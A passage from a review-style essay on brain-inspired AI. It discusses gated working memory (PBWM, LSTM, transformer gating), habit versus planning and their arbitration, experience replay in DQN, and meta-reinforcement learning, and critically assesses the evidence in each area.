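Here $g_t$ is the new information that could enter the cell. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell's content influences the rest of the network, and the forget gate $f_t$, which was added later, controls how much of its old content the cell keeps. Each gate takes a value between 0 and 1.

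PBWM and LSTM networks are both designed to learn when to change a memory and to protect it the rest of the time. They differ in how their gates work and how they learn. A PBWM gate is either open or shut, whereas an LSTM gate can be slightly open. For example, suppose an LSTM cell holds 0.8, its forget gate stays at 1, and its input gate is stuck at 0.01. If every distraction has a value of −1, the cell drifts to 0.6 after 20 steps.

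Partly open gates are useful for training, however, because gradient descent calculates how the final error would change if a gate opened a little more. The calculation traces errors back through every step, which is hard to reconcile with what neurons can do. PBWM avoids this calculation by relying on a reward signal. That makes PBWM a more plausible model of the brain, but it isn't a reason for engineers to prefer PBWM.

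LSTM's success in large speech-recognition and translation systems in the 2010s is not evidence for copying the basal ganglia. LSTM probably had some influence on models of the brain. *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (Rougier, Noelle and colleagues, 2005), which describes a forerunner of PBWM, cites the LSTM paper as one source for the idea of switching between keeping and updating a memory. It also cites a 1996 paper by three neuroscientists, Jonathan Cohen, Todd Braver and O'Reilly, so neuroscience and AI were working on the problem at about the same time.

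### Learning a rule instead of examples

Rougier and colleagues asked whether gating helps a network learn rules that apply to new stimuli. Their network had a memory layer of 30 units with a single gate, which learned from TD errors. An unexpected reward stabilised the contents of memory. When an expected reward did not arrive, the gate released the contents so that new ones could replace them.

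The stimuli varied along five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, with four features in each, which makes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. The four tasks were to name an object's feature, say whether two objects match, pick the smaller of two features, or pick the larger. Only one dimension mattered at a time, and it stayed the same for 200 trials.

Rougier and colleagues withheld one feature from each of four dimensions, which left $3^4 \times 4 = 324$ combinations for training, or 32% of the total. They then tested each network on stimuli that hadn't appeared in its training on that task, although the same features could have appeared in another task.

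The full network answered about 85% correctly. Alternatives with the same total number of units made about three times as many errors, which implies an accuracy of roughly 55%. They included a network with no separate memory layer, a simple recurrent network that copies its own previous activity, and the full network without its gate. The last is a proper ablation, and because that network could still hold activity over time, it separates the effect of gating from that of persistence alone.

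The gate helped because it kept the same memory units active throughout a block. While shape was the relevant dimension, these units gradually formed connections to every shape as circles, squares and triangles appeared, and came to represent "shape" in general. Without the gate, a new stimulus tended to activate different units, and the network memorised particular combinations.

The gate wasn't enough by itself. When the full network trained on two tasks instead of four, with the same number of trials, it made more than four times as many errors on new stimuli. With only two tasks, it had room for a separate representation for each, whereas four tasks pushed it towards a shared one.

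Rougier and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between how rule-like a network's units were and how well it generalised, but it is based on only four network configurations. They tested each network repeatedly during training and used its best result, so 85% is probably somewhat higher than an engineer would get without access to the test stimuli. They expect rule-like memory to be less useful for problems such as recognising faces, where categories have no sharp boundaries.

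Rougier and colleagues then used the network to simulate the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the player must work out the sorting rule from feedback and the rule changes without warning. After a change, the missing reward cleared the old rule from memory and the network tried another, without having to relearn its connections. When they removed some of the memory units, the network kept applying the old rule for longer, as patients with frontal damage do. Later researchers trained recurrent networks that similarly learn whole new tasks through changes in their activity.

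### Words in unfamiliar roles

Using a familiar item in a role it has never had is a harder kind of generalisation. For example, someone who has only seen "desk" used as a noun can still understand "I want to desk you". *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) tested whether extensions of PBWM could do something similar.

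The networks received three-word sentences such as "Bob ate steak" one word at a time, with each word labelled as the agent, the verb or the patient (the person or thing acted on). They then had to recall the word in a given role. Any of ten words could fill any role, so there were 1,000 possible sentences. Each network trained on 200 of them until it got at least 95% right.

Kriete and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network with three versions of PBWM. The first version could control what entered each slot, but all the slots influenced the answer at once. The second added output gates, which let one slot at a time influence the answer, and the third added pointers.

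With pointers, the network stores the word in one set of slots and its location in another. When it reads "steak", it might put the word in slot 7 and record "slot 7" in the memory for the patient. When someone asks for the patient, the network reads out the location, which opens the output gate of slot 7 and produces "steak". The memory for the patient only has to represent locations, which it has been trained on, rather than steak or any other word.

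The first of three tests used new sentences, but every word had appeared in every role in training. The second combined words that had never appeared together in training, such as "knife" and "tire". The third used two of the ten words as the patient, a role they had never had in training. Kriete and colleagues chart the average accuracies, which follow the pattern below.

| Network | New sentences | New pairings of words | Words in a new role |
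|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| PBWM with input gates | Good | Poor | Poor |
| PBWM with output gates added | Good | Good | Poor |
| PBWM with pointers added | Good | Good | Good |

Output gates helped with new pairings because the part of the network that produced the answer received only one word at a time. Without the gates, it received all three and learned which words happened to go together.

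This clearly demonstrates what each type of gate contributes on combinations that were absent from training, but it is weaker evidence that learning produced the result. Kriete and colleagues specified the code for locations by hand, gave the network each word's role, and designed the pointers partly for this kind of generalisation. The version with pointers also had 24 slots, compared with 15 in the other two versions of PBWM. Kriete and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike an ordinary computer program, the network can only point to places it has used before and can't nest pointers to arbitrary depth.

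The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for engineers. The baseline, a simple recurrent network, has no gates, so the experiment shows only that having gates and pointers is better than having neither. LSTM had existed for 16 years by 2013, and comparing PBWM with it would have shown whether the basal ganglia design had any advantage over the gates engineers already used.

### Gates that a transformer learned

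A transformer has no memory slots. Each token produces a key that labels it, a value that carries its content, and a query that the transformer compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The more closely the query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value the transformer reads. This operation is also called attention, but it selects among earlier tokens, all of which remain available.

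*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer learns to use this machinery as gates. Frank was a co-author, and the task descends from those used to test PBWM. The task has two registers, each holding a symbol. Suppose register 0 holds symbol 4 and the next line is "store, register 0, symbol 5". The correct answer is "different", because the register held 4, and 5 then replaces 4. If the line began with "ignore" instead, the answer would be the same but the register would keep 4.

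The transformer was tiny, with two layers of two attention heads each. It trained 60 times on the same 100,000 sequences, and the researchers chose a version that got every answer right on 1,000 new sequences of the same kind. The first layer gathered each line into a single summary, and the second gave 86.8% of its attention to summaries of "store" lines and 0.4% to summaries of "ignore" lines.

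To check that this pattern caused the answers, they changed one word in a sequence and copied the resulting internal signals into one part of the network while the network processed the original sequence. When they changed "store" to "ignore" and copied only the keys, the network's attention moved away from that line every time. When they changed the register named in the current line and copied only the query, attention moved to the other register's symbol. The keys therefore worked like input gates and the query like an output gate.

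Ordinary gradient descent produced this function in a network with no built-in basal ganglia circuit and no dopamine-like training signal, which suggests that engineers may not need to copy the circuit to get the function. But transformers already have some relevant structure, since their separate keys and queries provide something like an address for each item and a way to look it up.

Traylor and colleagues then trained the network 20 more times from different starting weights. Five of the resulting networks got every test answer right, and the other 15 averaged 97.7%. When the researchers repeated the copying experiments on all of them, three of the five perfect networks soon passed both tests completely, while some of the others scored as low as 49%. Those low-scoring networks still answered at least 94% of the ordinary questions correctly by some other method. The best shortcut the researchers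 tried, which ignored whether a stored symbol had since been replaced, scored only 80%.

Models can therefore reach high accuracy on the training task through different mechanisms, some of which may be more fragile than others. Traylor and colleagues suspect this, but they didn't test robustness, and they left experiments with more registers and unfamiliar symbols for later work.

In 2023, Bingbin Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a similar but simpler task, with one register and two symbols. The transformers did well on sequences like those in training but made occasional errors when the mix of instructions changed, while a small LSTM made none. One likely reason is that a transformer never erases anything, so it has to search through all the distractors, while an LSTM that has kept them out does not. Suppose the correct item's match score is 5 points higher than every other item's,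 and each point multiplies an item's weight by $e$. Among 10 distractors, the correct item gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94%, of the attention. Among 1,000, it gets 13%.

### Gates in larger models

Engineers have since added explicit gates to much larger transformers. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Zihan Qiu and colleagues, tested many ways to add them to language models with up to 15 billion parameters. The most effective gate was on the output of each attention head, where it can reduce what the head passes on. It improved scores, made training more stable and helped the models handle longer texts than they had trained on.

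The last of these gains is in generalisation, at a far larger scale than the PBWM experiments. But Qiu and colleagues trace their gates back to LSTM and train them by gradient descent. The gates control what an attention head passes on at each token, and the design has no equivalent of a memory slot that the model selectively fills or protects. To test whether a design based on the basal ganglia adds anything, researchers would have to compare gates like these with reward-trained ones in models of the same size, on sequences that differ from the training data.

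## Habit, planning and replay

An agent with a well-controlled memory can still walk to a piece of cheese that has gone bad. Psychologists test for a similar failure in rats with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat as many as it wants or by making it ill after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses, withholding the pellets so that the rat can't learn from pressing that the lever now leads to something it dislikes.

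If the rat presses less than rats whose food kept its value, its pressing was goal-directed, meaning it depended on how much the rat wanted the food. If it presses just as often, the pressing was a habit.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes both goal-directed and habitual behavior in rats. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food that has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain goal-directed even after extensive training. Checking the food tray, which comes just before eating, also seems to remain goal-directed, though the evidence for this is weaker.

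Brain damage can disrupt one kind of control and leave the other intact. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, don't form the habit and remain goal-directed however long they train. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

### Stored values and maps

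Daw and colleagues matched these two patterns to two families of RL methods, model-free and model-based control. A model-free agent chooses actions by their stored values, while a model-based agent chooses by predicting their consequences, for instance with a map of the maze and a record of what each room contains.

The trained maze agent stores a value of 8.1 for going right and 2 for going left. Suppose it learns, outside the maze, that the cheese has rotted and is worth nothing. A model-based agent uses its map to work out that going right is now worth 0, so it goes left for the crumb. A model-free agent has no record that the 8.1 came from cheese, so it goes right as before. Its values change only when it reaches the rotten cheese, and the drop then spreads back through the maze one step per run. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, it walks to the rotten cheese seven times before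 the value of going right falls below 2.

Planning also has drawbacks. Two choices at each of 20 steps make over a million routes, so a planner usually has to ignore most of them. An error in its map can also lead to bad choices immediately.

This is another case of independent invention. Engineers began writing programs that search through future moves in the 1950s, and psychologists developed the devaluation test in the early 1980s.

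### Where the match is imperfect

Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal plans. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) uses a method between the two families, called the successor representation. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each place, with later visits counting for less, and multiplies this by the reward there. In the maze, going right leads to the cheese with a weight of 0.81, so its value is $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. If the cheese rots, the agent changes the 10 to 0 and the value immediately falls to 0 without any search, so the agent passes the test. If someone blocks the corridor instead, the stored 0.81 is wrong and the agent has to relearn it, which makes it less flexible than a planner.

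A habit might also involve no stored values. Greenstreet and colleagues recorded action prediction errors, which strengthen whatever an animal does repeatedly. An action strengthened this way would also persist after its outcome was devalued.

Planning and habit also don't divide neatly between the cortex and the basal ganglia. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part, makes rats more habitual, so Daw and colleagues suggest that two loops may compete, each including both cortex and striatum. For *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned people during a multi-step task. They expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow a purely model-free prediction error, but it reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in the proportions that best explained people's choices. In a later review,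 Doll, Simon and Daw (2012) describe signs of model-based computation throughout the regions that researchers had considered model-free.

The more flexible system doesn't always generalise better, either. Geerts and colleagues simulated an experiment in which rats swam to a hidden platform with a landmark a fixed distance away. The experimenters moved both together at the start of each session. Intact rats first searched where the platform used to be. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, which supports a map of places, did better on the first trial because they relied on the landmark, but they improved little during the rest of the session. The simulated agents behaved like the intact rats when they had a map and like the damaged rats when they didn't. The simple response of following the landmark generalised well in this task because the landmark and platform were still the same distance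 apart.

### Sharing control

An agent with both systems needs a way to choose between them when they disagree, which researchers call arbitration. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training this is the planner, because a single discovery changes its estimates for every place on the map. Stored values become more certain with practice. Daw and colleagues also assumed that each step of planning adds some error, so the brain eventually uses the stored value for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not for checking the tray. A rat that learns two actions for two foods gets less practice with each, so the planner keeps its advantage.

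The simulations reproduced all these patterns, but the result for overtrained rats depends on assuming that planning is noisy. A computer can search a small map without error, so an engineer would use stored values mainly to save time.

Calculating uncertainty properly is expensive. Lee, Shimojo and O’Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed a cheaper method that estimates each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors. The planner's error is a state prediction error, which is large when the agent arrives somewhere unexpected. The model-free system's error is the usual reward prediction error. In a simplified version with both errors scaled from 0 to 1, reliability is 1 minus a running average of the error's size. The planner's share of control, $P$, then changes after each trial:

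$$P \leftarrow P + a(1-P) - bP \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{2R_{\text{free}}}} \qquad b = \frac{1}{1+e^{2R_{\text{based}}}}$$

$R_{\text{free}}$ and $R_{\text{based}}$ are the reliabilities of the model-free system and the planner. Control moves from the model-free system to the planner at rate $a$, which falls as $R_{\text{free}}$ rises, and back at rate $b$, which falls as $R_{\text{based}}$ rises. The constants are set to 1 and 2 here, but in the full model researchers fit them to each person's choices.

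Suppose both reliabilities start at 0.6 and the latest error counts for half of the running average. On trial 1, the agent reaches a place that its map gave a 90% chance, so the state error is 0.1, but the reward is far from the stored value. On trial 2, the agent reaches a place that its map gave only a 10% chance, but the reward is close to the stored value.

| | Before | After trial 1 | After trial 2 |
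|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction error | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward prediction error (size) | | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Planner's reliability | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| Model-free reliability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Planner's share of control | 50% | 56% | 49% |

The agent then averages the two systems' values, weighted by their shares, which can make it inflexible. If the cheese has rotted, the planner values going right at 0, while the stored value is still 8.1. With a 56% share for the planner, the average is about 3.5, so the agent still goes right instead of taking the crumb, which is worth 2. It would take the crumb only if the planner's share rose above 75%.

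The shortcut also rates a system as less reliable when the environment is random, even if the system has nothing left to learn. If a path leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, even a perfect map produces a state error of 0.5 every time, so its reliability settles at 0.5. Daw and colleagues' measure avoids this because it counts only the system's uncertainty about the true value.

There is some evidence that people share control in roughly this way. Lee and colleagues found activity in the lower side of the prefrontal cortex that tracked the two reliabilities. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that 24 adults tended to plan more when they had four options instead of two, but relied more on stored values when the results of their actions were also unpredictable. However, the paper's model calculates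 the planner's values on every trial, even when the model-free system is mostly in control, so a program that copied it would save no computing time.

### A test on ten tasks

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether arbitration helps an artificial agent generalise. They used data from 82 people who played a game in which two left-or-right choices per trial led to coloured tokens worth money. On some trials only one colour paid, which favours planning, and on others any colour did. The probability that a choice led to its usual destination switched between 90% and 50%.

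They compared six models of three types. Two were double deep Q-networks, which correct the DQN agent's tendency to overestimate values. Two were meta-learning agents, recurrent networks that can adapt to a task through changes in their activity. The last two used arbitration to combine a planner with model-free learning. One of these used Lee and colleagues' original estimate of reliability, and the other grouped prediction errors into clusters so that its estimate could adapt to changing conditions.

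In this paper, "reliability" means how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's. The researchers fitted each model to people's choices, let it play the game, and checked whether changes in the goal and in uncertainty affected it as they had affected the person. Only the adaptive arbitration model passed. A meta-learning agent predicted people's individual choices best, but some of these changes affected it in the opposite way from people. This is a useful warning against judging imitation by predictive accuracy alone, but even a model that closely resembles people can perform badly when conditions change.

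The test of generalisation used ten two-stage tasks that differed in how the states were connected and in whether the transition probabilities stayed fixed, drifted, switched abruptly, or both drifted and switched. Each of the six models had a version for each of the 82 people, and every version played all ten tasks, for a total of 4,920 simulations. A model succeeded on a task if it earned significantly more than an agent that chose at random.

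| Model | Training tasks | Training aim | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double deep Q-network | One | Match a person's choices | 0 |
| Double deep Q-network | All ten | Earn reward | 0 |
| Meta-learning | One | Match a person's choices | 4 |
| Meta-learning | All ten | Earn reward | 6 |
| Original arbitration | One | Match a person's choices | 6 |
| Adaptive arbitration | One | Match a person's choices | 9 |

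Adaptive arbitration also scored higher than the best meta-learning agent on all six tasks that both solved, by 0.02 to 0.16 in normalised reward. This looks impressive, particularly because the meta-learning agent had trained on all ten tasks.

The baselines make the result hard to interpret. One double deep Q-network was trained on all ten tasks but didn't beat random choice on any of them, including those with fixed probabilities. The tasks have only a few states and two actions, so this failure suggests an unsuitable set-up more than a general weakness of deep RL. Outperforming that network is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

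The researchers also froze every model's parameters before the test, which probably affected the models differently. A Q-network stores what it has learned in its weights, so freezing them stops it from learning. An arbitration model's parameters are quantities such as its learning rates, so it can still update its values and its map after every trial when they are fixed. A meta-learning agent with frozen weights can also adapt, through its changing activity. The ranking in the table is what you would expect if the test mainly measured which models could still learn.

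The arbitration models also had planning built in, and every test task had the two-stage structure that suits their planner. None of the six models was a planner without arbitration, so the study didn't test whether arbitration adds anything to planning alone. The closest thing to an ablation is the comparison between the two arbitration models, in which the adaptive one solved three more tasks. This suggests that how an agent estimates reliability matters.

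Finally, the ten tasks aren't independent tests. Adaptive arbitration scored 0.71 on two and 0.60 on another two, and one of the ten appears to correspond to the training task. Kim and colleagues warn that their results don't imply that deep RL can't generalise.

Later studies have applied the arbitration model to people. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* analyses behaviour from 63 people and brain scans from 28 of them, and again links reward prediction errors to the ventral striatum and state prediction errors to parts of the cortex. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* uses the model to study obsessive–compulsive disorder. These studies help establish whether people arbitrate in this way, but they don't test whether doing so would make a machine better at new tasks.

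### Planning in unfamiliar worlds

A more demanding test of planning comes from a doctoral thesis by Zhao (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Zhao trained agents on one set of grid worlds and tested them on others outside the range of their training, at several levels of difficulty. The thesis develops three methods:

- An attention bottleneck limits how many objects the agent's model can consider at once. An agent crossing a room might consider the door and a nearby obstacle but leave out the furniture, so unfamiliar furniture shouldn't disturb its plan.
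- Skipper, a planning framework, breaks a long task into shorter ones. The agent generates a few intermediate states, estimates how hard it is to get from one to another, and plans a route between them.
- A feasibility evaluator rejects impossible targets. A planner that generates its own targets may propose standing inside a wall, or returning to a room whose door has locked behind it, and most such agents pursue these targets anyway.

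Zhao reports that the bottleneck significantly improved generalisation beyond the training tasks, that Skipper was robust to changes in the task distribution, and that the evaluator significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. The thesis includes ablations of the bottleneck and Skipper. This makes it better evidence about generalisation than Kim and colleagues' comparison, though grid worlds are much simpler than a building or a busy road.

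The evaluator can also reject an impossible plan before the agent acts on it. Arbitration guards poorly against such plans because it takes control from a planner only after the planner's predictions have failed.

The connection with the brain is loose. Descriptions of conscious attention and the idea that people normally reject delusional beliefs inspired the design in Zhao's thesis. But Zhao borrowed what these processes achieve, and engineers had to work out how to achieve it in a network.

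### A fast learner that trains a slow one

Arbitration treats the two systems as rivals, but a planner can also help by teaching the model-free system. In a model by Priestley and Akam (2026), *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, a fast learner, probably in the frontal cortex, supplies part of the target for a slow one in the basal ganglia. The error becomes

$$\delta = r + \gamma\bigl[k\,V_{\text{fast}}(s') + (1-k)\,V_{\text{slow}}(s')\bigr] - V_{\text{slow}}(s)$$

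where $k$ sets how much the fast learner contributes. With $k = 0$ this is ordinary TD learning.

Suppose the fast learner already has the correct values for the cheese maze, all the slow learner's values are zero, $k$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 9 = 4.05$ when the agent leaves the start and $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$ when it leaves the corridor. The slow learner can improve its value for the start on the first run, whereas ordinary TD learning needed three runs.

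The errors also grow as the agent approaches the cheese. This could explain why dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already expects. In the model, this rise fades as the slow values catch up, because the two learners' values then match and the errors return to zero.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it consists of simulations of earlier dopamine recordings. In most of them, the fast learner's learning rate was 0.5 and the slow learner's was 0.01. One of the paper's reviewers asked for a justification of this fifty-fold gap. The reviewers also pointed out that ordinary TD models can reproduce some of the same recordings. A machine that learned this way could acquire habits quickly, including bad ones if the fast learner's map were wrong. The simulations don't test how such a machine would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

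### Experience replay

Experience replay improves stored values without a map. The agent records its experiences and trains on them again, as if they had just happened. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 because trial-and-error learning wasted experiences by using each one once and then discarding it. Replay also helps a neural network retain what it learned about situations it hasn't encountered for a while.

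Neuroscientists later found something similar in the hippocampus. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in particular places, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat was exploring. In 2006, David Foster and Wilson found that when rats stopped after running along a track, their place cells replayed the run in reverse order while they were still awake.

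Replaying a run in reverse would be useful for TD learning. Suppose an agent learns only after its first run, by replaying it backwards from the cheese with a learning rate of 0.5. The gallery's value rises to 5, the corridor's to 2.25 and the start's to 1.01. An agent that learned in the order it walked took three runs to reach the same value for the start.

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind made replay a standard part of deep RL by using it in DQN. They called it biologically inspired in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), and by then it was reasonable to cite the hippocampus. But Lin's replay method preceded the main discoveries about hippocampal replay, so those discoveries can't have inspired it.

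Mnih and colleagues also measured what replay contributed by training DQN with and without it, and with and without a separate, slowly changing copy of the network for calculating targets. Each version played five Atari games for 10 million frames, and the table gives each version's best average score.

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target copy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
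| *Enduro* | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| *River Raid* | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Removing replay from the full agent lowered its score by 61% to 97%. This is one of the largest effects of any component with a counterpart in the brain. Replay mattered more than the target copy in every game except *Seaquest*.

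Replay helps partly because successive moments in a game are very similar. A network that trains on them in order may spend a long time adjusting to one part of the game and lose what it learned about another. Random samples from a large store of past experience mix many situations. Replay also lets the agent learn more from the same amount of play, since DQN trains on each experience about eight times on average. The ablation doesn't show how much each benefit contributes.

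Replay makes learning off-policy, which completes the deadly triad and risks instability, but in DQN the benefit of mixing experiences evidently outweighed that risk. Some later agents changed what the replay memory contains or how they sample from it. For example, Wang and Uchibe's robot kept rewards and punishments separate.

### Stable training and changing conditions

The ablation is strong evidence that replay makes training more effective but, like other Atari results, little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Replay can also make it harder for an agent to adapt when the task changes. DQN stores its last million experiences. If the rules change when the store is full, 100,000 steps later only about 10% of the experiences it samples reflect the new rules. The other 90% keep pulling its values towards what was right under the old rules. Lin warned in 1992 that old experiences could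 become irrelevant or harmful if the environment changed quickly. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton found in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) that too large a store could significantly harm learning even without such a change. But keeping old experiences helps if the old conditions return, because the agent hasn't forgotten them.

An agent could adapt faster by correcting its memories. Suppose the maze agent learns that the cheese has rotted and changes the reward in every stored visit from 10 to 0. Replaying those visits then lowers the value of going right without another walk to the cheese. This is close to planning, because the agent uses its stored experiences as a map of the maze. Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, similarly trains a model-free learner on imagined experiences generated by a learned model. Either agent could pass the devaluation test if it had time to replay before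 it chose and the layout of the maze hadn't changed.

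## Learning how to learn

Replay and planning both depend on what an agent already knows. In an unfamiliar maze, it has no useful memories and no map, so it has to learn from scratch with the same slow learning rule. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Training slowly changes the weights of the agent's neural network over thousands of tasks. The trained network then adapts to a new task through changes in its activity, while its weights stay fixed.

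Suppose cheese is behind one of two doors in each maze, and the correct door varies between mazes but stays the same within each one. A trained agent that finds nothing behind the left door chooses the right door on every later visit. The failure changes the agent's activity but not its weights, which training has already set so that this change in activity leads it to the right door.

Ordinary transfer is a broader idea that covers any case in which training on one task helps with another, for instance because the agent can already recognise a door. Fine-tuning means training the model's weights further on the new task. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, combines meta-learning with fine-tuning by searching for starting weights from which a few updates are enough to learn a new task.

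### Slow training, fast adaptation

Two teams published the same basic method in November 2016: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers draw a task at random from a family of tasks and clear the activity of a recurrent network.
2. At each step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, along with anything it can observe, and chooses its next action.
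3. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole task.
4. After many tasks, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new ones.

The best action differs from task to task, so no fixed habit earns much reward. The network can do well only if the early rewards in a task influence its later choices. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

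### A two-armed bandit

In one of Wang and colleagues' task families, a slot machine has two arms. One pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the better arm varies between episodes. The table shows how an episode might start, along with an ideal learner's probability that the left arm is better.

| Trial | Choice | Result | Chance that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% |
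| 1 | Left | Reward | 75% |
| 2 | Left | Nothing | 50% |
| 3 | Left | Nothing | 25% |
| 4 | Right | Reward | 10% |
| 5 | Right | Reward | 4% |

Each result changes the odds by a factor of three. A failure on the left arm also makes the right arm more likely to be the better one, even though the agent hasn't tried it yet. Q-learning would change only the value of the left arm. The trained network doesn't have to calculate these probabilities explicitly, but training favours weights that make it behave as if it did. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), such a network approximates the best possible strategy for its family of tasks if it is flexible enough to represent that strategy and training finds the best weights.

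Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit task, in which each arm's chance of reward was independent of the other's, and then fixed its weights. On new episodes, the network lost less reward than UCB but more than Gittins indices, a method that is optimal for this kind of problem. The researchers averaged the results of the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would have done worse.

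Duan and colleagues tried more arms and more pulls. The table gives the average total reward.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | RL² | UCB | Gittins indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 438.9 | 457.6 | 463.7 |

RL² fell behind on the longest problem. The same network matched Gittins indices when the researchers trained it to imitate them, so it could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through RL.

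Meta-RL has a clearer advantage when the tasks share a structure that standard methods don't use. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its exact reward indicated which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching through the other ten arms would earn 11 on average.

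### Harlow's monkeys

The phrase "learning to learn" comes from experiments that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. He showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food, and let them choose one. He repeated the choice for six trials, shuffling the objects' positions but keeping the food under the same object, and then introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys took several trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were almost always right from the second, even if that guess had been wrong.

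Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain learns to learn by a form of meta-RL. In their theory, the recurrent network is the prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. Prediction errors carried by dopamine slowly adjust the connections in this network. Over many related tasks, the network's activity becomes a second, faster learning system.

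In a simulation of Harlow's experiment with pictures on a screen, trained networks, like the monkeys, chose correctly from the second trial with pictures they had never seen. However, the published learning curve averages only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest level. Training was similarly inconsistent in the 2016 version, where 43% of runs reached the ceiling in the better of two designs.

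Five other simulations reproduced findings about learning and dopamine. In one, the odds of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. Like people, the network behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in volatile periods. The learning rates that fit its behaviour were thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 that the researchers used to train its weights, so the two learning systems can work at very different speeds.

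The theory could also explain behaviour that looks like planning. Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train the network on a two-stage choice task, and its choices followed the pattern psychologists usually attribute to a planner. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based learner ($r^2 = 0.89$) and had almost no relation to those of a model-free one. This only partly matches the results in people, because Daw, Gershman and colleagues had found both kinds of error in the human striatum.

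These simulations show that the mechanism could produce the findings, but not that the brain uses it, as NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* also points out. More direct support came in 2023 from Ryoma Hattori and colleagues, who trained mice on a task in which the better of two options kept switching. Blocking changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, stopped the mice from improving over many sessions. Mice that were already experts could still adapt from trial to trial. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites this work as evidence for the theory. The results fit the division between slow changes in connections and fast changes in activity, but they don't establish that dopamine does the slow training.

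### The algorithm came before the brain theory

Harlow made his observation first but didn't supply a mechanism. Engineers had shown by 1990 that a network with fixed weights could learn, and in 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to learn new functions from examples. The 2016 papers extended this approach to RL. Wang and colleagues first presented the prefrontal theory in 2017, and in their 2018 paper they describe it as drawing on recent advances in AI.

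Some neuroscientists had already used the term "meta-learning", but for the narrower idea that the brain adjusts single settings such as the learning rate. The problem came from animal behaviour, engineers found a method, and that method then led to a theory of the brain. The success of meta-RL in machines therefore isn't evidence that copying the prefrontal cortex works.

### New tasks from the same family

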